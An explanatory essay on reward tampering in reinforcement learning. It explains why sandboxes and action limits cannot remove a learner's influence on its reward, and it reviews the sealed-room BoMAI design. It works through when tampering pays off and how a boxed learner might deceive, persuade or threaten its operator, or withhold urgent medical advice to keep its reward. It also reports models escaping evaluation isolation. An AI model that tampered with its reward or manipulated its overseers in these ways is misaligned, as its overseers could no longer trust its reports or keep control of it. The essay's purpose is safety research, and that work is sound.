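# Why sandboxing and action restrictions cannot remove reward tampering opportunities for embedded learners

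## How reward reaches a learning system, and why limits on its actions leave it some influence

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system with rewards. The system produces an output (a chess move, a motor command, a paragraph of text), something scores the result with a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that outputs followed by high rewards become more likely. Nobody has to specify how to do the task, as long as good work gets more reward than bad work.

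A learning system's reward is a number produced by a sensor, a program, a memory chip or a person, all of which exist in the same physical world as the system. The system can raise its reward by doing the task better, but in principle it can also do so by acting on whatever produces the number. Researchers call the second method reward tampering. The obvious defence is to keep the learner away from whatever produces its reward, either by enclosing it behind a barrier or by restricting its actions. Such defences work, often very well, but they can't remove all of the learner's influence on its reward, because a learner with no such influence would have nothing to learn from.

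### A robot that collects cans

In a standard textbook example, Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe a mobile robot that picks up empty soda cans in an office. Its learning component makes only high-level decisions: search for a can, wait for someone to bring one, or drive back to base and recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. Most of the time the reward is zero. In many such tasks, the rewards add up over an *episode*, a stretch of interaction with a beginning and an end, and training shifts the system toward whatever choices produced larger sums.

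In a *Markov decision process*, at each time t the learner receives a description of the current state, S_t, and picks an action, A_t. One step later it receives a reward, R_{t+1}, and a new state, S_{t+1}. The function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each combination of next state s′ and reward r, given state s and action a. The reward cannot be mistaken in this model, because it is defined as whatever number is drawn from p. The learner's task is to collect as much reward as possible.

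Sutton and Barto note that in a real robot, the machinery that computes the reward is presumably inside the robot's own body. They still count it as part of the environment because it "defines the task facing the agent", and so must be beyond the agent's ability to change arbitrarily. But a learner that cannot change its reward arbitrarily may still be able to tamper with it slightly, and p(s′, r | s, a) does not distinguish reward gained by tampering from reward gained by doing the task.

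Now suppose someone builds the robot. An infrared beam crosses the mouth of the bin, and each can that falls through breaks it. A program counts the breaks, a memory chip stores the count, and a wireless link sends it to the computer that runs the training. Once a week the office manager reviews the totals and corrects any that seem wrong. Any of these parts can fail, and the robot's arm can reach several of them. If its gripper passes through the beam, the count goes up by 1 even though no can has fallen. The robot might also influence the manager's corrections, since the two meet in the corridor throughout the week.

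In the textbook picture, the reward that the learner observes always matches the true one. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, calls this the *secure feedback assumption*. Without it, the *true reward*, which the designers meant to signal, can differ from the *observed reward*, which reaches the training algorithm. *Corruption* is the difference between them that comes from the state of the world, such as a gripper in the beam. The *reward process* is everything that turns what happened into the observed reward, which here means the beam, the program, the chip, the link and the manager.

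An *embedded learner* is a learning system that belongs to the same physical world as its reward process. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts embedded agents with a person playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. The paper uses "dualistic" for agents that, like the player, have a clean boundary between themselves and their environment. An embedded agent is made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings and has no well-defined input and output channels. The designer's drawing shows the can robot with one output channel and three possible actions, but the physical robot on the office floor also has weight, casts a shadow, and emits heat and radio noise.

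### Tampering and gaming

Suppose the robot learns to tip out its bin and pick up the same cans again. The reward process is working as designed, since the rule is "one point for each can collected" and the robot is collecting cans. This is *gaming*, or raising the reward by exploiting a badly written rule without altering it. Passing the gripper through the beam is *tampering*, which means raising the observed reward by influencing the reward process itself.

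Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the line in the same place and divide tampering into two kinds. One kind affects the implemented reward function, the program that converts information into a number, as when someone rewrites the counter. The other affects the information that goes into that program, as with the beam. They also point out that the mathematics does not settle where the line falls. A standard Markov decision process does not label any part of the world as the reward function, so a person has to decide which parts count and which conditions the designers were relying on. People can disagree about this, and an engineer might well insist that the gripper case is gaming, since the rule in force was really "one point for each break of the beam".

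The classification still has practical consequences. A steel box around the counter prevents anyone from rewriting it, but doesn't stop cans from going through the beam twice, because the designers deliberately left that route open.

A *sandbox* is a physical or software barrier meant to limit what the learner's outputs can reach, such as a locked room or a virtual machine without a network connection. An *action restriction* limits which outputs the learner may produce or have carried out, as the can robot's three-item menu does.

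Sandboxing and action restrictions affect the *tampering opportunity*, which is whether any available output would change the reward process. They do not affect the *tampering incentive*, which is a learning method's tendency to favour outputs because they tamper. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction, stating that tampering depends on a system's capability to tamper and on its incentives. Either can exist without the other. If a learning method has the incentive but no opportunity, the system it trains behaves well for as long as the barrier holds. If the method lacks the incentive, the system may occasionally tamper by accident, but training does not reinforce the behaviour because of the extra reward.

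### The argument in five steps

The case against perfect isolation needs no assumption about how clever the learner is.

1. A system learns by reinforcement from its own outputs only if its reward depends on those outputs.
2. The dependence is physical: some chain of causes runs from the output to the reward process.
3. A chain of causes that delivers an output for evaluation can also deliver influence on whatever does the evaluating.
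4. Cutting the chain completely would end the influence, but the reward would then no longer depend on the output, and learning from the output would end too.
5. Isolation and action restrictions can therefore shrink a learner's influence on its reward process, but cannot guarantee that it is zero while the learning goes on.

Policy gradients, a common family of training algorithms, show why a system can learn only if its reward depends on its outputs. After an output a in state s, the algorithm changes the system's parameters θ in proportion to r · ∇log π(a | s), where r is the reward and π(a | s) is the probability that the system gives to that output. This makes the output more likely, and more strongly so for a larger r. Probabilities sum to one, so making some outputs more likely makes others less likely, and the average of ∇log π(a | s) over the system's own outputs is exactly zero.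 If r does not depend on a, the average update is therefore also zero, so the parameters change only through random noise and the system learns nothing.

A sceptic has better grounds to question the third step. The reward process has to change in some way to evaluate an output, as when a transistor flips or a rater reads a sentence. The designers intend that influence. Tampering requires an output that changes the process in a way they did not intend, so that the reward is higher than it should be. The question is whether allowing the intended kind of influence also means allowing the unintended kind.

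It is hard to deny that a learner's outputs can change a human rater, since reading changes the reader. Whether they can change a program that computes reward depends on the program. Suppose the program receives a digit from 1 to 9, marks that square on a noughts-and-crosses board and checks for three in a row. A careful engineer could go through every possible sequence of inputs and verify that none of them alters the program. That check would leave out *side channels*, which are physical effects not described in the source code, such as heat, current draw or radio emission, that carry influence or information though nobody designed them to. Different inputs make a processor draw slightly different currents, but probably no sequence of nine digits could use this to produce a false win.

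The third step therefore claims only that some output changes the probability of some difference in the reward process. The change in probability may be tiny, and the difference need not raise the reward. It follows that the designer cannot guarantee zero influence, but the argument does not establish how large the influence is.

The argument does rule out using ingenious forms of isolation to remove all of the learner's influence. A designer could write the learner's output to a disk, switch the learner off, carry the disk to another building and have it scored a month later by people who have never heard of the project. This would greatly reduce the learner's influence but not remove it, because the scorers must still receive the output to score it.

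### The same argument as a diagram

Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors use *causal influence diagrams*, graphs that show which decisions, events and rewards can affect which others. Squares stand for the learner's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first may causally affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square marks information available to the learner when it makes that decision.

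For the can robot, draw a square A₁ for its action at time 1. Draw one circle, S₂, for the state of the office a moment later, including which cans are in the bin, and another circle, Θ₂, for the reward function as it is implemented at that moment. Finish with a diamond, R₂, for the observed reward. Two paths lead from the square to the diamond:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The path through S₂ is the one that the designers want: the robot moves cans, and the reward responds to the cans. The path through Θ₂ is tampering. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a 2019 post, show the same pair of paths in a small grid world where the learner can either push diamonds to a goal area or push around the words that define what counts as a reward. (Influence on the reward function's inputs needs an extra circle, between the office and the diamond, for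 what the beam registers.)

If such a diagram has no path from A₁ to Θ₂, the robot's action cannot affect the reward function. A path means only that the action might affect it, because the probabilities attached to an arrow might not depend on the variable where the arrow starts. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a diagram can show only that an incentive to influence something is absent.

Only a perfect barrier would justify deleting the arrow from A₁ to Θ₂, because deleting it means assuming that each possible future reward function is exactly as probable under one action as under any other. A sandbox makes those probabilities nearly equal, so the arrow must stay, even though the influence it represents is very small.

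### How much influence is enough

Uesato and colleagues have a short proof, in an appendix, that gives a usable answer to how weak a learner's influence on its reward must be before tampering stops being worthwhile. The proof concerns the simplest possible learner, one trained by *myopic optimisation*, so that each action is judged only by its own immediate reward. The reward is an *approval* score, a supervisor's rating of the action that already takes its expected long-run consequences into account.

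Call the best honest action a* and the tampering action a′, and write δ(a*) and δ(a′) for the supervisor's true ratings. Somewhere among the possible next states is one in which the reward process is corrupted, so that the observed rating comes out higher by an amount L. Both actions might lead there. On average, then, the learner observes:

for the honest action, δ(a*) + P(corrupted | a*) · L

for the tampering action, δ(a′) + P(corrupted | a′) · L

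Subtract the first line from the second. Let D be the difference between the two probabilities, meaning the extra chance of reaching the corrupted state that comes with tampering. Let G be the honest gap, δ(a*) − δ(a′), meaning how much better the supervisor truly rates the honest action. The advantage of tampering is

D · L − G

and it is positive exactly when L is greater than G / D.

Suppose tampering adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the reward, so D = 0.001, and the honest gap is 0.5. Tampering then yields more expected reward only if L exceeds 500. If legitimate ratings run from 0 to 1, that requires a rating more than 500 times the highest legitimate one, which a single line of code could reject.

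If that line of code confines the observed reward to the range from 0 to 1 on every step, corruption can add at most 1, and D · L is at most 0.001. A one-step learner facing these odds then loses at least 0.499 by tampering.

L can be much larger in longer episodes. If training credits an action with all the reward that follows it, and the corruption lasts (for example, someone bends the bracket that holds the beam and nobody bends it back), then L is the sum of the bonuses on every remaining step, rather than one step's bonus. The cap still limits each bonus to 1, but it doesn't limit their sum, which can pass 500 once the episode has more than about 500 steps left.

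The 500-step threshold assumes that honest work would have earned nothing on the later steps, which is the case most favourable to tampering. If honest work earns 0.5 a step, corruption adds only the other 0.5, and the threshold doubles to about 1,000 steps. If honest work already earns 1 on every step, corruption adds nothing, and no episode is long enough to make tampering worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues similarly mention that there is no incentive to tamper with a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state.

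The attempt also does not have to succeed the first time. In an episode of 10,000 steps, honest work that earns a reward of 0.5 per step brings in 5,000. Another policy attempts tampering on every step and earns nothing until it succeeds. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance, success takes 1,000 steps on average. The policy then earns the maximum reward of 1 on each of the remaining 9,000 steps, for a total of about 9,000.

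*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward capping as a possible defence and adds that the designer might have to cap the total reward rather than the reward per step. In the present example, a cap of 100 on the whole episode would be enough, because 0.001 times 100 is 0.1, well below the gap of 0.5. However, honest work beyond the hundredth point would also earn nothing. Discounting also limits the total. Many algorithms multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, with γ a little below 1, so even an endless run of 1s adds up to only 1 / (1 − γ). This sum is 100 when γ = 0.99, which is too little to make tampering worthwhile, but 1,000 when γ = 0.999, which can be enough.

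Restrictions enter the calculation through D. A stronger sandbox, a smaller set of actions or an output filter makes any given action less likely to disturb the reward process. The table keeps the honest gap at 0.5 and shows how large the reward from tampering must be, or how long the effects must last, before tampering gives the learner more total reward than acting honestly.

| Extra chance of corruption (D) | Corruption needed in a single step | Steps needed at up to 1 per step, if honest work earns 0 | Steps needed, if honest work earns 0.5 per step |
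|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | more than 50 | more than 50 | more than 100 |
| 0.001 | more than 500 | more than 500 | more than 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | more than 500,000 | more than 500,000 | more than 1,000,000 |

A barrier that is a thousand times better makes tampering a thousand times harder to justify, but the inequality keeps the same form. Banning the tampering action doesn't change the form either, because the comparison then moves to the next-best tampering action, which has a smaller D or a larger honest gap. The size of the corruption becomes irrelevant only if D = 0 for every remaining action.

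In their proof, Uesato and colleagues assume that some action leads to different outcomes than the honest one, pick a state that the two actions reach with different probabilities, and place a large corruption there by hand. This establishes that a corruption could exist that would mislead an ordinary learner, but we would need measurements to find out whether a particular sensor in a particular building has such a weakness and, if it does, how large D and L are.

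### What happens to a barrier as learners improve

D depends on both the barrier and which outputs the learner can come up with, although the table presents it as a property of the barrier alone. Early writers on the subject expected this dependence on the learner to be the problem with isolation.

Amodei and colleagues (2016) observe that even something as abstract as the score in a board game has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors. They infer that no implementation of an abstract goal can be perfectly faithful, since some sequences of actions would physically replace the implementation itself. They recommend careful engineering, including sandboxes that separate the learner from its reward signal, but add that "we cannot expect this to catch every possible bug". Programmers do not expect testing to find every fault in ordinary software, and they expect more faults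 in larger programs. Amodei and colleagues claim that a workable hack on the reward likewise becomes more probable as the learning system and its available strategies grow more complicated.

In their 2019 post, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter make a stronger claim about what happens as agents become more capable. They consider isolating or encrypting the reward function and do not expect either method to scale indefinitely, because "a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses". They prefer to leave the opportunity for tampering in place and remove the incentive, for instance by having the learner judge its plans with its current reward function, which they call current-reward-function optimisation.

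Both statements were expectations. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues themselves described hacks of this kind as beyond the learners of the day in most environments. There is more evidence now. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got around controls in July 2026 that were meant to isolate them from the internet during evaluations. Getting past a barrier is not the same as tampering with a reward, but it is evidence about whether barriers hold. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied the tests used to score language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task by issuing commands. Putting the scoring program in a separate environment removed most of the exposed routes to an undeserved score but left others open, including some that no form of isolation the study examined could close.

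On this evidence, the 2016 comparison with software bugs holds up well, because isolation catches many tampering opportunities but misses some. The 2019 claim is harder to settle. Better learners raise D and better barriers lower it, so the claim depends on which improves faster, and the five-step argument does not address that.

### Where the argument does not bite

Most reinforcement learning research to date has had no reward tampering problem, and any account of the argument has to be consistent with this.

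In a simulated board game, the learner outputs a move, the simulator updates the board, and separate code works out the result and passes it to the training algorithm. No legal move is an instruction to the operating system. Kumar and colleagues consider the feedback in many current uses of reinforcement learning uninfluenceable because the action space is clearly separate from the feedback mechanism in this way. They include many robot laboratories, where the robot's work area is physically separate from the computers that calculate its reward and run its training. Although they built REALab to study tampering, they acknowledge that careful design may satisfy the secure feedback assumption in some cases.

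Amodei and colleagues use a board game to make the opposite point, with a player that tampers with the sensor that counts the score. The two examples are compatible because the learners have different outputs, even if the game is the same. A learner that moves wooden pieces with a mechanical arm, on a table that also holds the scoring sensor, has outputs that the learner in the simulator lacks. In the simulator, D may not be physically zero, but an engineer can treat it as zero because there is no known way for a move to corrupt the score.

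Learning from data collected beforehand (*offline* learning) escapes the argument for a different reason. The data record actions and the rewards that followed, and those rewards depend on the outputs of whoever or whatever generated the data. The new learner's own outputs reach no reward process during training, so the argument's first premise does not hold. Kumar and colleagues accept that tampering opportunities may then be absent or severely limited, but they expect realistic uses to alternate between collecting data, learning from it and acting, so that the current learner influences every new batch. A new learner can also pick up tampering from old records. If the system that generated them was passing its gripper through the beam, the data include that behavior and the inflated counts that followed.

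Outside these cases, the learner has some influence over its reward. It is useful to ask separately whether that influence is large, whether training can find it, and whether it is worth using, because the answers can differ for the same machine.

For a learner that works by trial and error, the main obstacle to tampering is often discovering it. With D = 0.001, the learner needs about a thousand tampering attempts on average to get a single corrupted reward, and it loses 0.5 in honest reward on each attempt. Ordinary training would usually have abandoned the action long before then. The learner might therefore never arrive at the 9,000-point policy in the example above, even though that policy yields more reward than honest work. A learner that plans with a model of the world can select tampering without first stumbling on it, if the model predicts what tampering would do.

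A learner with a short list of actions may still be able to tamper with its reward. Kumar and colleagues point out that a single high-level action can set off a long sequence of small movements, so one choice may be enough. For example, "search for a can" is only one of a robot's three actions, but it moves an arm with a gripper throughout the office.

To show when an influence is worth using, they compare permanently replacing the mechanism that collects users' ratings, so that it always returns the maximum, with gently steering what users pay attention to. The replacement has a huge L, but its D is small because designers can more easily anticipate and block it. Steering attention gains little each time but is much harder to rule out. Neither is better in general, so a designer who guards only against the replacement has not dealt with small gains that are hard to prevent.

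A learning system might not use a route to higher reward even when one is open. Zheng and colleagues measure separately whether a test exposes a route to an undeserved score and whether a given run uses that route or solves the task honestly.

The hardest factor to engineer away is how closely the task is tied to the reward process. The designer of the can robot can move the counter to the ceiling, out of the arm's reach, and the robot can still collect cans. Kumar and colleagues observe that this separation is easier when the task is to move inanimate objects than when it requires talking with the supervisor who provides the feedback. A learner that has to talk with its supervisor cannot do its job without acting on its reward process.

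## A sealed room with a human operator

A designer who cannot separate a learner from its supervisor can still seal both in a room. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical system of this kind, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The learner and a human operator share a room that no information can leave while the door is shut. The learner picks its outputs to maximise reward in the current episode only, and the episode ends before the door opens.

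The forerunner of this design is the "oracle", a system that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an oracle and found that even this narrow role presents considerable challenges. An oracle behind a perfect barrier still affects the world through its answers, because the person who reads them can leave and act on them. Cohen and colleagues accept that the person will leave, and try to ensure that whatever happens outside comes too late to change the reward the learner is working for.

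### The room

At each step, the learner displays a short text on a screen. The operator reads it, types a short reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no outside connection, and it runs a formally verified operating system, which means there is a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification.

The room has one door. Pressing the button to open it ends the episode, gives the learner a reward of 0 and a blank reply for every remaining step, and then unlocks the door. The next episode starts when an operator comes back in and the door locks again. A time limit keeps any episode from running forever.

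The operator is there to give rewards, not to act as a guard. Cohen and colleagues would let a program reward simple tasks, but nobody knows how to write one that scores a research agenda or a good argument. A second person, the mentor, chooses the learner's actions for some entire episodes so that the learner can learn from them. The mentor takes over more often when the learner expects to find out a lot, and the probability of this falls towards zero over time. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a 2019 forum post that presented the design for criticism, Michael Cohen explained that a human does the exploring because a learner driven by its own curiosity would have to try killing everyone to check whether that unexpectedly gave a high reward.

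An appendix to the paper describes how to build the room. The operator sits in a glass box. A near-vacuum surrounds the glass box, followed by a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals. The computer sits in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues consider the job much safer than a coal miner's and think a nation or a large company could afford the construction.

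Even here, the builders aim only to keep the operator from sending more than a chosen number of bits to the outside during an episode. Sound travelling through the glass box's solid support is the hardest for them to block, and they propose to damp it and mask the rest with random noise. They also consider whether someone outside could locate the operator by the neutrinos a human body blocks, but a typical person blocks only about one every few years.

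The room encloses the reward process as well as the learner, so the operator, the lasers that register the reward and the memory that stores it are all inside. In the can robot example, this would mean locking the robot, the beam, the counter and the office manager in the office together until the day's scores were recorded. The robot could still influence the manager as much as before, but it could no longer affect its reward through the world outside the office.

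### Why both the room and the short horizon are necessary

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and honest work earns 0.5 per step. At step 40, the learner persuades the operator to go out and pay a technician to rig the computer so that it always records a reward of 1. When the operator presses the button, the remaining 60 steps earn nothing, so the learner loses 30 points. The rigged computer raises rewards only in later episodes, which the learner does not consider when choosing its actions. If the learner waits until the final step to persuade the operator, it loses almost nothing but still gains nothing.

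Cohen and colleagues call a learner in this position "properly unambitious", meaning that it is indifferent to what happens outside the room. It has no reason to seek power there, but also no reason to avoid causing harm.

If the room stays the same but the learner optimizes the sum of reward over all future episodes, it recovers the 30 lost points within the first 60 steps of the next episode, because each step now gives 0.5 more reward than honest work would. After 1,000 episodes, the extra reward comes to 50,000. The room only delays the extra reward until the operator reaches the technician.

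Now suppose the horizon stays short but the computer has an internet connection. The learner spends its first 20 steps hiring someone to alter the scoring program, giving up 10 points of honest reward. If the plan works, the other 80 steps yield 1 each instead of 0.5, a gain of 40. The plan therefore raises its expected reward whenever the chance of success is above one in four. A shorter episode leaves less time for such a scheme and less to gain from it, and some later proposals, such as *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), rely on a short horizon without a sealed room. But an episode long enough for a connected learner to do substantial work may also be long enough for it to reach its own reward process.

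With both features in place, the causal influence diagram has no path from the learner's action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode. Cohen and colleagues nonetheless warn against concluding too much from the diagram. It shows how the world works, but the learner acts on its own model of the world, which could contain such a path.

### The reward is still in memory

Someone can still alter the episode's rewards after the door opens, although they are supposed to be fixed by then. As Cohen and colleagues note, the rewards are stored on a computer, and what is stored there can be changed later.

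The learner has to infer where its rewards come from. It considers many *world-models*, which are programs that predict the next reply and reward from everything that has happened so far. At the start of each episode, it plans with the most probable one. In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator enters, while in another it is the number that ends up in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both models have predicted every reward equally well.

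The learner's best behaviour differs between the models, though. Under the stored-number model, it could gain by tricking the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that changes the memory cell to the maximum. The short horizon doesn't prevent this, because the altered number would still belong to the current episode even though it was changed after the episode ended.

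More experience doesn't help either. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two models after some observations equal their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to those observations. If two models always assign the same probabilities, that ratio is 1, so whichever starts ahead stays ahead. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) later treated this as a general problem in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. When a reward is supposed to tell an idealised agent that the world is in a satisfactory state, the agent may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. They discuss possible remedies, including short horizons, and their concerns about them.

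Since evidence cannot separate the two models, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter work on the prior. Each world-model in BoMAI is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with two working memories. One is unlimited, but the machine can use it only between episodes. The other has a fixed number of cells, ℓ, and is the only one available for working out what happens during an episode. The prior weight of a model is proportional to

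β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1,

so every additional cell multiplies the weight by β.

A model in which the reward is whatever the operator enters can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and update it afterwards, when memory use isn't penalized. To output a reward during the episode, the stored-number model must first compute what the operator will do after leaving and whether that will change the stored number. If this takes 20 more memory cells and β is 1/2, the stored-number model starts at a disadvantage of about a million to one. If β is 1/100, the disadvantage is 10^40 to one.

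The follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), keeps this remedy but also counts the information a Turing machine can hold in its internal states. Doubling the number of states has the same effect as adding one memory cell, so the revised prior penalises ℓ + log₂ S, where S is the number of states. A model therefore cannot avoid the penalty by storing information in its states instead of its memory cells.

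### What the theorem proves

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if the reward it predicts for an episode corresponds to something in the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the learner's actions in that episode. The number the operator types meets this condition, but a memory cell that someone might alter next week does not.

The safety result depends on the *Space Requirements Assumption*. Suppose a world-model is not benign but, from some point on, predicts the consequences of the learner's actual behaviour almost perfectly. Under this assumption, it always needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment. Intuitively, modelling both the room and the world outside it takes more memory than modelling the room alone.

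Given this assumption, the *Eventual Benignity* theorem states that

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, the selected world-model is always benign) = 1.

By making the memory penalty severe enough, the designers can therefore bring the probability of eventual good behaviour as close to 1 as they like. The proof has three parts:

1. The selected world-model eventually becomes almost perfectly accurate about the behaviour that the learner actually engages in.
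2. If the prior favours the true model by more than c to 1 over all the models that need more memory, taken together, the chance that those heavier models keep returning to first place forever is below 1 in c. Lowering β makes c as large as the designers want.
3. A model that is accurate but not benign would have to be one of the heavier models, by assumption. Outside that 1-in-c chance, such a model eventually stops being selected.

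The argument depends on the assumption, and the evidence for it is weak. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median and compared its width with the number of variables describing the task. Larger tasks generally had wider networks, from a width of 20 for a task with 2 variables to 1,600 for a task with 24. But another task with 24 variables needed a width of only 400, so width also reflects how hard a task is. Testing the assumption requires comparing a task with a larger one that contains it plus some surroundings, and the ten tasks include no such pair. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and present the exercise only as a sign that someone could test the assumption.

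There is also reason to doubt the intuition, because an accurate model of the operator has to represent much of what the operator knows and expects about life outside the room. Such a model may not need much extra memory to follow events there. The assumption can still hold if the extra amount is very small, since a severe enough penalty makes even one memory cell decisive, but it fails if some dangerous and accurate model needs no extra memory.

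A separate theorem shows that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the human mentor would. Both proofs assume that the true environment is among the learner's candidate models, so running the algorithm would require simulating the entire world alongside a great many alternatives, which nobody can do. Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "wildly intractable" but hope its design features will carry over to practical systems.

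BoMAI has a short horizon because its planning rule adds up only the rewards of one episode. A practical system would more likely be a neural network trained on short episodes, and it isn't obvious that such a network would have a short horizon too. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, distinguishes this myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the system's own reasoning disregards later consequences. According to the post, a limited time horizon may also fail to rule out a system that behaves well during training for the sake of other goals.

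### What happens before the limit

The theorem's guarantee holds "from some episode onwards", but the theorem does not specify which episode, and a more severe penalty may postpone it. Suppose the true model needs 1,000 cells and a crude, inaccurate one needs 900. With β at 1/2, the crude model starts ahead by a factor of 2^100, and the learner needs 100 bits of evidence (each bit doubles the odds) before the true model catches up. With β at 1/1,024, it needs 1,000 bits. The crude model might be harmless, but the Space Requirements Assumption does not guarantee this, because it covers only accurate models.

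*How BoMAI Might fail*, a forum post responding to the 2019 paper, illustrates the problem with an imaginary angel. Each time the learner devises a plan to take over the world after the episode ends, the angel stops it. The learner eventually finds that such plans never bring extra reward and gives them up, so the angel has to intervene only a finite number of times. In reality there is no angel, and the learner may need to succeed only once.

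Cohen had already faced a related objection to an earlier version of BoMAI, which penalised world-models for being slow instead of for using a lot of memory. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* pointed out that a model which leads the learner to corrupt its memory makes a false prediction each time and loses probability, so it can do this only finitely many times, with or without a special prior. Cohen replied that he had wanted a result that did not depend on dangerous behaviour in the meantime. He later revised the prior after the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out its strange behaviour over finite times, and eventually replaced it with the memory penalty.

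Unlike trial and error, the penalty can push the stored-number model down the ranking before anyone has tampered with anything. The theorem does not show that this happens before the first attempt, and for that period Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. The learner never sees the outside world directly, but it can quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, and the mentor can teach it this repeatedly during the early episodes. They expect it to learn this well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the outside. This order is plausible because the fact about the door is simple and comes up often, but it is less certain if the operators type in a lot of information about the world from the beginning, as they might when seeking help with medical research.

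The safety result also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. Cohen and colleagues note that all results in computer science share this assumption. It is a formality in most of computer science, but here it means the theorem can show only that the learner has no motive to have its memory altered, not that the memory is safe.

### Persuasion, deception and threats

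Inside the room, the learner has a strong reason to influence the operator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it has an incentive to give convincing answers, and that these will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise correct answers.

Suppose a sound answer deserves a reward of 0.6 and a convincing but faulty one deserves 0.2, but an operator who is fooled enters 0.9 for the faulty one. The honest gap G is 0.4 and the corruption L is 0.7. The faulty answer brings more expected reward whenever the learner's chance of fooling the operator, D, is above 0.4 / 0.7, or about 57%, and a more secure room would not change any of these numbers.

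The penalty for opening the door can make the answers worse. Wei Dai, commenting on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, asked what would happen if an operator described some symptoms and asked whether they called for emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, the learner still answers no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and the learner would lose the rest of its reward. Cohen conceded that the design suits only tasks that the operator can judge without leaving.

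Cohen and colleagues consider deception tolerable because people can try again. When someone discovers that an answer was faulty, a better-informed team goes in to hear another one, then spends a further episode having the learner make the strongest case against its own answer. Over several rounds, the operators become harder to fool. This seems reasonable for a bridge design or a chemical synthesis, where a test outside the room will expose a bad answer. It works less well for a moral argument or a long-term research strategy, where a persuasive mistake might go undetected for years and each new round exposes more people to the learner's persuasion. Cohen reported that he and Dai never quite agreed on whether repeating this process would turn answers that look good into answers that are good. Christiano also worried that someone relying on answers that merely look good would soon fall behind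 people with less restricted AI advisers.

Cohen and colleagues are more concerned about threats. The learner could demand a high reward and threaten to cause damage outside the room. It would have no reason to call off the damage, because its objective doesn't include the outside world. They don't regard this as extremely dangerous, for two reasons. The learner can affect the outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, and a threat of worldwide catastrophe is probably not the most credible one available.

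The advice to do nothing assumes that the operator knows which actions would carry out the threat. Cohen and colleagues themselves say that the operator might unknowingly act as the learner's agent. An operator who never acted on anything the learner wrote would be safe, but then there would be no point in running the machine. A bluff is also enough, because the operator only has to believe the threat until they have entered the reward.

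The button protects the operator better. If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the learner gains at most 0.5 on each remaining step if the operator gives in to a threat, and loses 0.5 on each if the operator walks out. A threat therefore increases the learner's expected reward only if the operator is more likely to give in than to leave. Friendly persuasion doesn't carry this risk, so it is the more likely problem.

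Persuasion can also have effects that outlast the episode. The first scenario in *How BoMAI Might fail* is a convincing argument that humans should do whatever AIs want. Such an argument would be an excellent way to get a high reward from the operator, who might then leave the room and spread it. Dai had raised a similar concern in the 2019 discussion, and Cohen paid a $40 prize for it. BoMAI's objective favours ideas that win over an intelligent adult within one episode, and many of those will probably win over other people too, even though BoMAI's reward is the same whether or not the operator repeats them.

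The 2021 paper proposes two variants that aim for correct answers instead of convincing ones. One puts two learners in the room to argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. The learner the operator sides with gets the reward, but both lose if the door opens early. The hope is that false arguments are harder to defend against an intelligent opponent.

The other variant has no reward. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability, p, that it will happen. The learner tries to maximise the expected value of log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't, so it does best by leaving the operator with accurate expectations. It learns about outcomes from a record of past events, which it treats as independent of its own actions, so it expects no benefit from rigging the record. Cohen and colleagues still keep this variant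 in the sealed room, because outside it the learner would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with something better at prediction.

In the 2019 discussion, Cohen described how an earlier form of this idea could go wrong. If most of the events the operator has to predict are proposed treatments that fail, the learner's best advice might be to predict failure for every treatment. And if the events cover every subject, an operator who asks about cancer might get a lesson in economics, because the operator knows less about economics. Both answers would improve the operator's predictions without deception, but they wouldn't answer the operator's question.

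### Weak points in the walls

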